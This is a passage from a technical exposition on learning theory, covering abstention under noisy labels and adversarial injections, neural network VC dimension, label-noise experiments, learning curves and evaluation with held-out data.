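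VC dimension 1 does not always force this error either. Suppose the class consists of thresholds, and the learner knows σ and has unlimited training data. It can find the lowest and highest thresholds with training error at most σ. These two disagree on inputs with probability at most 2σ under P, and f lies between them. If the learner rejects the inputs on which they disagree, its remaining predictions match f, so its total loss is at most 2σ + τ, or 0.04 in the example. If the class instead consists of functions equal to 1 at one integer, those that nearly fit the training labels can disagree about any rare input, and rejecting all of these inputs adds a lot to the loss.

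### An upper bound that requires knowing σ

Rejectron comes within a constant factor of the lower bound after one change. With correct labels it considers only rival rules that agree with the ERM rule h on every training example. That would now exclude f, because h follows the wrong labels. Goldwasser and colleagues instead give each rival c a score:

(share of the test sample that the learner still accepts and on which c and h disagree) − Λ · (share of the training sample on which they disagree).

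While the highest-scoring rival scores above ε, Rejectron rejects every input on which that rival and h differ. The weight Λ sets how much disagreeing with h on training data lowers a rival's score.

Two short arguments limit the loss on the samples themselves.

In each round, Rejectron newly rejects a share of the test sample that is at least Λ times the share of the training sample on which c and h disagree. These test shares add up to at most 1, so Rejectron rejects at most 1/Λ of the training sample.

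Suppose f is wrong on a fraction σ of the training labels. The ERM hypothesis h is wrong on no more than that, so h and f disagree on at most 2σ of the training sample. When the algorithm stops, the score of f is at most ε. Therefore the accepted examples on which h and f disagree make up at most 2Λσ + ε of the test sample, and f itself is wrong on a fraction τ of that sample.

Increasing Λ lowers the bound on rejections but raises the bound on errors. The sum 1/Λ + 2Λσ is smallest at Λ = 1/√(2σ), where it equals 2√(2σ). For σ = 0.02, this gives Λ = 5, with upper bounds of 0.2 on rejections and 0.2 + ε + τ on errors.

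In the diagnosis example, a rival that assigns 1 to one rare diagnosis scores about 0.1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. With a smaller ε, Rejectron rejects all ten diagnoses and loses 0.1, which no learner can improve on. Suppose instead that the clinic saw only the dangerous diagnosis. With Λ = n + 1, the setting for correct labels, a handful of mislabelled training photographs would rule out the correct rival, and Rejectron would accept every test case and get every one wrong. With Λ = 5, the rival scores about 0.95, and Rejectron rejects the diagnosis.

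The theorem for future examples has larger constants. With probability at least 1 − δ,

errors on Q ≤ 2√(2σ) + 2τ + 4ε\*,
rejections on P ≤ 4√(2σ) + 4ε\*,

where ε\* = 4√((d·ln(2n) + ln(48/δ))/n). At σ = 0.02 the terms with σ are 0.4 and 0.8. They add up to 1.2, and a learner that rejects everything loses only 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The sum of these terms falls below 1 when σ is below 1/72, or about 1.4%. At σ = 0.0001 it is about 0.085, compared with a lower bound of 0.0035. The two bounds always differ by a factor of 24 when τ = 0 and n is very large. For the running example's d = 10 and δ = 0.05, bringing the sampling terms below 0.01 takes about 2.4 billion examples of each kind.

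The learner has to know σ to set Λ, whereas ERM in the ordinary agnostic setting needs no such number. Guessing σ too high leads to some extra rejections. If σ is 0.02 but the learner sets Λ = 2.5, the right value for σ = 0.08, the limits on the samples are 0.4 for rejections and 0.1 for errors. Guessing too low can remove the guarantee, because the limit on errors can exceed 1. With σ still 0.02 and Λ = 50, the right value for σ = 0.0002, that limit is 2 × 50 × 0.02 = 2.

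### Streams with injected examples

PQ learning gives the learner a clean training sample and all the test inputs at once. Extra training examples with correct labels don't hurt Rejectron, as long as the training set still includes n clean examples and Λ exceeds the total number of training examples. But a diagnostic tool usually receives cases one at a time and has to learn from the same stream on which it makes predictions.

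*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models such a stream as T rounds. In each round, either nature draws an input from a fixed distribution D or an adversary injects an input of its choice. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label, which always follows one rule in the class. The learner is not told which inputs were injected. Its loss is the number of wrong predictions in all rounds plus the number of abstentions on inputs drawn from D. The adversary may inject any number of inputs, but abstaining on them adds nothing to the loss.

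Without the option to abstain, a learner can't guarantee few errors even for thresholds. If the true threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an adversary can send 0.5, then the midpoint of the half that contains the threshold, then the midpoint of the quarter that contains it, and so on. Each label is a fair coin toss given the earlier ones, so any learner is wrong in half of the rounds on average, although one threshold fits every label.

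The midpoint sequence also rules out a guarantee at VC dimension 1 in selective learning, a setting that Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant studied in 2021. In this setting, the learner watches a labelled sequence, chooses a moment and a window length, and commits to one rule for every example in that window. Whatever window and rule it chooses, its expected error there is one half, while the true threshold makes no errors.

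Abstaining on single inputs does help. For thresholds, the learner can again avoid all mistakes by abstaining in the gap between the inputs labelled 0 and those labelled 1. The i-th genuine input falls in this gap with probability at most 2/i, and injected inputs can only narrow the gap, so over 10,000 rounds the learner abstains on fewer than 20 genuine inputs on average.

For other classes, a learner that abstains whenever the label is uncertain abstains too often. If each function equals 1 at exactly one integer and 0 elsewhere, the label of every unseen integer is uncertain until a 1 appears, so the learner might abstain on nearly all genuine inputs. Predicting 0 on unseen integers is better because the first mistake reveals the whole function, so the learner makes at most one mistake however many inputs the adversary injects. A good general method must detect when a mistake would be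 this informative.

### If the learner knows the distribution

Goel and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by shattering. Let ρₖ be the probability that the rules that still fit all the labels seen shatter k fresh draws from D. The learner starts with k = d. When an input x arrives, it computes what ρₖ would become under each possible label.

- If one label would reduce ρₖ to less than 0.6 of its current value, the learner predicts the label that leaves ρₖ larger. If that prediction is wrong, ρₖ shrinks by at least 40%.
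- If neither label would reduce ρₖ that far, the learner abstains.

When ρₖ has fallen to T⁻ᵏ, the learner moves from k to k − 1. It makes at most about 2k·ln T mistakes before each move, and summing over all k gives a total of order d² log T. Injected inputs cannot undo this progress because additional correct labels never increase ρₖ.

The learner rarely abstains on genuine inputs. If a set of k draws is shattered whichever label x receives, then adding x gives a shattered set of k + 1 points. When the learner abstains, both labels keep at least 0.6 of ρₖ, so at least 0.2ρₖ of the probability lies on sets that are shattered under both labels. Averaged over genuine inputs, the probability of such sets is ρₖ₊₁. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a genuine input with probability at most 5ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ. The thresholds for changing k keep this below about 5/T, which means about five wrong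 abstentions for each value of k. At the end, ρ₁ is at most 1/T, so the learner can abstain on every input whose label is still uncertain and still rarely abstain on genuine ones.

The total loss is therefore of order d² log T. To achieve this, the learner must know D very precisely, since it has to compare probabilities as small as T⁻ᵈ. A straightforward estimate would take a number of clean examples that grows as T raised to a multiple of d.

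### If the distribution is unknown

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that when the learner does not know D, its loss can be at least of order √T, even at VC dimension 1. They use an infinite tree in which every node has infinitely many children. Each rule assigns 1 to the nodes on the path from the root to some node, and 0 to all others. The VC dimension is 1 because any single node below the root can receive either label, but no two nodes can receive all four label patterns. Two nodes on different branches cannot both be 1, and if one node is an ancestor of the other, the ancestor cannot be 0 while the descendant is 1.

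Let T = 10,000 and divide the rounds into 100 blocks of 100.

1. The adversary draws a random path. Starting at the root, it selects 100 children of the current node, picks one of them at random as the next node of the path, and repeats this 100 times. The true rule assigns 1 to this path.
2. In each block, the inputs are uniform draws from the 100 selected children of one path node, starting with the root in the first block and moving one step down the path with each new block. Exactly one of the children has label 1.
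3. One block, chosen at random, is genuine, and D is the uniform distribution on its 100 children. In the other 99 blocks, the adversary injects inputs drawn in the same way.

The learner sees the same stream whichever block is genuine, so abstaining carries an expected penalty of 1/100, the chance that the current block is the genuine one. Predicting 0 on a child it has not seen before is wrong with probability at least 1/100, because any of the remaining children might be on the path. Predicting 1 is at least as risky, except in the rare case that only one child is left. Information from one block does not help the learner in the next, because the adversary chose the next child independently.

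So the learner's loss is at least 0.01 for each new child until the one on the path appears. In a block of 100 draws, this happens about 44 times on average, for a loss of about 0.44. Over 100 blocks, the loss is about 44. In general, it is about 0.43√T. The published proof has a somewhat smaller constant, which gives a loss of 20 for 10,000 rounds. A learner that knew D would make at most one mistake by abstaining on everything outside D's support and predicting 0 on unseen children inside it.

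Unlike in the diagnosis example, all the labels here are correct, but the learner cannot tell which inputs will count against it if it abstains. A loss of 44 in 10,000 rounds is 0.44% per round, and this rate falls towards zero as the number of rounds T grows, whereas the loss of order √σ from wrong training labels remains.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) describes how a learner can trade mistakes for wrong abstentions. For a certain class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces every learner to make, on average, at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions. With a million rounds and α = 1/3, a learner that averages fewer than three mistakes against this adversary must therefore average at least 5,000 wrong abstentions. Goel and colleagues' method for VC dimension 1 matches this trade-off up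 to constants and a logarithm. It replaces the unknown D with the inputs seen so far, and its total loss at the balanced setting is of order √(T log T).

### What learners can achieve on such streams

Edelman and Goel generalized that method. The learner computes a score by leaving out each small group of past examples in turn and measuring how uncertain the group's labels would be given all the other examples. It predicts only if a wrong prediction would lower the score by a fixed amount, and otherwise abstains. The score can rise only a limited amount per round, which limits the number of mistakes. For suitable classes, the first i genuine inputs include only a few on which the adversary could make the learner abstain after it has seen the rest of them. Since genuine inputs arrive in random order, the latest is rarely one of these few.

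A finite inference dimension is enough for the method to work. Suppose each rule gives every input a numerical value and predicts 1 when the value is at least zero. The inference dimension is the smallest k such that any k inputs include at least one whose label is determined by the labels of the others and the order of their values. The loss is then of order T^(1−1/k), up to logarithmic factors. Linear rules in the plane have inference dimension 5, which gives T^(4/5). Edelman and Goel lowered this to T^(2/3) with a weaker condition, in which two labelled points and their order are enough to certify a third label.

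The result for linear rules is notable because Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 2021 that, without extra assumptions, these rules cannot be learned robustly when an attacker adds correctly labelled training examples to cause an error on one chosen test case. In a stream, the attacker can still inject thousands of inputs to cause an error on one genuine input, but this attack adds only one to the total loss if the learner handles the injected inputs well.

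For general classes, Yu and Blanchard's algorithm AbstainBoost runs many copies of a learner like the one for known D. Each copy treats a different small set of rounds as genuine and uses those inputs to estimate the shattering probabilities. If there are enough genuine rounds, this choice is correct for at least one copy. The algorithm discards copies that make too many mistakes, ignores the early predictions of the others, and takes majority votes. For any α up to 1/4, it makes at most on the order of T^(4α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) wrong abstentions, up to logarithmic factors. The two powers of T are equal at α = 1/5. The result shows what is possible in principle, but the algorithm is impractical because it needs a copy for every small set of rounds and every labelling of that set.

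The table gives the bounds known in February 2026 for an unknown D. An adaptive adversary can respond to the learner's earlier predictions, and an oblivious one fixes its injections in advance. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Class | Adversary | Order of the total loss | One million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | adaptive | √T | 1,000 |
| Axis-aligned rectangles on k measurements | adaptive | k√T | 2,000 for k = 2 |
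| Linear rules in the plane | adaptive | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Any class of VC dimension d | oblivious | d²T^(4/5) | 63,000 for d = 1 |

At d = 10, the last bound is smaller than T only after more than 10 billion rounds. AbstainBoost also handles adaptive adversaries for some classes, including linear rules on any number of measurements, but its bound again has T to the power 4/5. Yu and Blanchard left open whether any learner can keep its loss well below T against adaptive adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension.

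## Checking whether the worst case applies to the model at hand

Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples, fit every label in the sample and still predict well on new data. The guarantees above don't explain this, because the VC dimension of such a network is so large that, with any realistic sample, the bounds allow any error rate. The guarantees are still correct, but they hold for every distribution, and a practitioner usually faces only one or two.

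### The VC dimension of a neural network

A feed-forward network computes weighted sums in successive layers and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) determined almost exactly the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers.

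Depth raises the VC dimension because it lets a network read many labels from one weight. We can write the labels of m points as the binary digits of a single weight and use the later layers to read out the digit for the current input. With k such weights, the network stores the labels of km points, and extra layers let it read more digits from each weight. For the upper bound, if we fix which ReLUs are active on each input, the output is a polynomial in the network's W weights. Such polynomials can produce only a limited number of sign patterns, and multiplying that limit by the number of activation patterns bounds the growth function.

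*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) extends this argument to transformers, the networks behind language models. The result covers hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring earlier positions. Practical models use softmax attention, which blends information from all positions, and the known bounds for it are much weaker.

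| Network | Largest VC dimension, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Units that output only 0 or 1 | W·log W |
| ReLU units | between WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W |
| Hard-attention transformer, T input tokens | between WL·log(TW/L) and WL·log(TW) |

A ReLU network of realistic size, with colour images of 28 by 28 pixels as input, three hidden layers of 512 units and a single yes/no output, has 1.73 million weights. The explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues gives d ≤ 116 million for this network. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the double-sample argument then requires about 320 billion correctly labelled images, and the agnostic bound for ERM requires about 31 trillion images. CIFAR-10, a standard data set for networks of this size, has 50,000 training images.

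### Networks trained on random labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a tighter proof would not help much. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The results below are for training without explicit regularisation, such as penalties on large weights.

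| Network and data | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

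Suppose a theorem guarantees that the error is at most the training error plus B, where B depends only on the class, n and δ. The theorem must also hold for random labels, where the small Inception network has a training error of zero and a test error of 90%. B is therefore at least about 0.9, so the theorem cannot explain why the same network has a test error of only 14% with the true labels.

The experiment also suggests a lower bound on the VC dimension. Grouping the ten classes into two sets of five makes each random label yes or no with equal probability. By Sauer's lemma, a class of functions with VC dimension below 25,000 can produce fewer than half of the possible yes/no labellings of 50,000 images. If networks of this size can fit at least half of them, as the experiment suggests, their VC dimension is at least 25,000. The rare-point construction then gives a distribution with correct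 labels on which any learner's expected error after 50,000 examples is at least 9%, so no guarantee that holds for every distribution can be lower than that.

Many researchers have since argued that training favours simple rules among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this argument relies on the authority of classical VC theory, whose theorem does not cover it. The theorem is about small classes of rules, which it proves lead to good generalisation, whereas the newer accounts call an individual rule simple, for example because its weights are small. No theorem connects that property to low error on new data. Zhang's team had already found a counterexample for small weights. For a linear method on handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390 but cut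 the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### Training on partly wrong labels

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with a wrong sum. After 4,000 training steps the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It memorised the wrong answers only later, and its accuracy on new sums stayed close to perfect. An intermediate layer still carried information about the correct digit, which the last layer replaced with the memorised one.

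Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used much heavier noise. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The outputs were poor at that noise level, but keeping only the dominant frequency in each unit's weights gave nearly perfect accuracy on new sums. This required knowing that such networks represent modular addition with waves, and a general-purpose method recovered less. Early in training, the networks also fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones, the opposite of what happened in the four-digit experiment, so stopping early does not reliably prevent memorising errors.

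With 80% noise, the correct answer to a sum was still the most likely label here. It had probability 20%, while each wrong answer had only 0.7%, because the errors were spread evenly over 112 alternatives. This gap plays the same role as the margin h in Massart noise. At the same noise rate, it would be much smaller if the errors were concentrated on the same wrong answer.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error on a model that sorts messages into named categories. The model was trained on 2,818 examples and reached 86.9% accuracy with unaltered labels.

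| Altered training labels | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 (no detectable change) |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 |
| 20%, always to the most easily confused category | −7.4 |

When 20% of the labels on a twelve-option question are wrong, the correct label leads the next most common one by 78 percentage points if the errors are random and by 60 if they all go to one option. The smaller lead probably explains only part of the difference, because the option chosen for the errors was also the one that was already hardest for the model to rule out. Each row comes from a single training run.

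In reinforcement learning, several groups had reported that language models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such data set were correct. After they removed these, training on the rest gave accuracy 8 to 10% lower than training on correct answers, and no better than rewarding the model only for formatting its answer correctly. Human errors in a data set of database queries lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

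### What the bounds leave open

The 320 billion figure is an upper bound on the number of images needed, so a network may still succeed with 50,000. The lower bound of 9% applies only to a distribution built to defeat the learner. That distribution gives each of nearly 25,000 images a probability of 1/50,000 and a label decided by a coin toss, so nothing the network learns about one image helps with another. By contrast, ordinary photographs that look alike usually share a label.

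Some newer bounds depend on the trained network itself and are small enough to be informative. PAC-Bayes bounds, for example, limit the average error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the data. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), such bounds now exist even for large language models, but they apply to compressed versions. One covers a version of Llama 2 that stores each weight in two bits, and it may not hold for the original model.

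### Learning curves for one distribution

A learning curve shows the expected error as the sample grows. In the worst-case theory, the adversary may choose a new distribution for every n, so the bound at each n follows whichever curve is highest there. An actual project collects more examples from one data source, so its expected error follows a single curve.

In the rare-point example for correct labels, nine points have probability 0.006 each, and the expected error is still about 0.01 after 165 examples. With the same probabilities and 1,000 examples, it falls to 0.027 × 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00007. The adversary can still force an expected error of 0.0017 at n = 1,000, but only by switching to rarer points.

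Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, classified all the possible rates when the labels are correct and the distribution stays fixed. For every class with at least three rules, the best learner's error falls in one of three ways: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. A finite VC dimension rules out arbitrarily slow rates, but the rate could still be either of the other two.

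Thresholds have d = 1 and illustrate both. If the readings are positive integers, the learner can predict 0 everywhere until it sees a 1, then put the cut at the smallest reading labelled 1 so far. It makes no more errors once it has seen the smallest integer that ever occurs with label 1. If that integer has probability p, the chance of still missing it after n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the readings are real numbers spread evenly over an interval, the learner usually can't hope to see such a smallest reading, and the gap between the true cut and the nearest example shrinks only as 1/n.

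The choice of learner matters more here than in the worst case. If every integer reading has label 0, ERM may put its cut just above the largest reading seen and mislabel every larger one, while the learner above makes no errors.

*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) extends the classification to arbitrary labels for ERM, and *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) does so for the best learner. For all four classes below, the worst-case rate is of order 1/n with correct labels (ln(n)/n for some ERM learners) and 1/√n with arbitrary labels.

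| Class | Correct labels, best learner | Correct labels, any ERM | Arbitrary labels, best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labellings of ten points | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Thresholds on positive integers | exponential | 1/n | almost exponential |
| Functions equal to 1 at exactly one integer | exponential | ln(n)/n | almost exponential |
| Thresholds on real numbers | 1/n | 1/n | faster than 1/√n |

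For arbitrary labels, the first row follows from the earlier bound for finite classes. If g is the gap between the lowest error among M rules and the next lowest, ERM chooses a worse rule with probability at most M·e^(−ng²/2). In the agnostic example with ten coins, a bias of 0.0442 forces an excess error of 0.01 at 2,900 examples. With the same bias, the excess error is only about 0.0004 at 29,000 examples. An adversary who may reduce the bias as n grows can still force about 0.003.

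A learner can't compute a sample size from these fast rates, because p and g depend on the unknown distribution. The learning curve can also fall slowly for a fixed distribution when the class is very rich. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares two cases in which a learner must see each situation once to learn it. If K situations are equally common, the error falls as e^(−n/K). If their frequencies follow a power law, with a long tail of rare situations, the error also falls as a power law.

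A learning curve is easy to measure but risky to extrapolate. Khan and Misri trained on samples of seven sizes and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levelled off at 99.9% accuracy, although a second labeller agreed with the test labels only about 97% of the time.

### A held-out set with trusted labels

Testing a finished model on fresh labelled examples, drawn independently from the distribution of interest, gives an upper bound on its error whatever its VC dimension. If the model makes no mistakes on 100 examples, its error is below 3% with 95% confidence. If it makes none on 299, the bound falls to 1%.

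Choosing among models on the same set weakens the guarantee. With 15,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error rises from 0.01 for one fixed model to 0.016 for the best of 100.

The held-out labels need to come from a better source than the training labels. In the example of the ten rare diagnoses, annotators who always mislabel the dangerous one would mislabel it in the held-out set too, and a model that repeats their mistake would get a perfect score. Biopsy results could supply the labels instead, and a sample of 299 photographs drawn from the training mix would have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous case.

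A held-out set measures accuracy only on the distribution it was drawn from. In the study of message sorting, the same language model wrote the training data and all 1,065 test items, so the accuracy of 86.9% may not carry over to messages from real customers.

### Repeated annotation

The disagreement rate between two independent annotators can also be used to estimate the average noise. Suppose they disagree on 10% of inputs overall. If the noise rate η is the same for every input, then 2η(1 − η) = 0.1, which gives η = 5.3%. If a fifth of the inputs have coin-toss labels and the rest have no noise, the annotators still disagree on 10% of inputs, but the average noise is 10%. The average noise lies between these two values as long as η(x) never exceeds one half. Testing a claimed cap on η(x) still requires disagreement rates within groups of similar inputs.

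The pattern of disagreements also matters. In Khan and Misri's data, a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on questions with named options, the model chose the option most easily confused with the recorded one, which suggests that some label errors are systematic.

Careful correction can also find mistakes that annotators share, which comparing their labels would miss. Zhu and Kang had one person correct each of 600 database queries and another verify the correction, and 372 of the queries were changed. A noise rate taken from a data set's documentation can therefore be far too low.

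### A classifier that separates training from test inputs

To check for distribution shift, we can train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, using equal numbers of each, and then measure its accuracy on held-out inputs from both sources. This needs no labels for the original task. The letter-recognition experiment used such a classifier to decide which images to reject.

No classifier can tell the two input distributions apart with accuracy above (1 + V)/2, where V is the total variation distance between them. An accuracy of 75% therefore means V is at least 0.5. With 1,000 held-out inputs from each source, an accuracy above 52.7% is evidence of a shift at the 95% level.

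An accuracy near 50% is much weaker evidence that there is no shift. The classifier may be too simple to detect the shift, or the samples may be too small. It also uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect a change in how the same inputs are labeled.

High accuracy does not show that the model will fail, either. If a new camera adds a date stamp to every test image, the classifier can reach 100% while the original model works as before. In the rare-diagnosis example, the best classifier reaches 95%, because every test photograph shows a rare diagnosis, while only a tenth of the training photographs do. That accuracy correctly indicates a large shift, but not which of the ten is dangerous. The classifier's scores are still useful for deciding where to spend a labelling budget, because the training data offer the least evidence about the inputs it most confidently assigns to the test set. Estimating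 the error on the test distribution, however, requires trusted labels for a random sample of its inputs.
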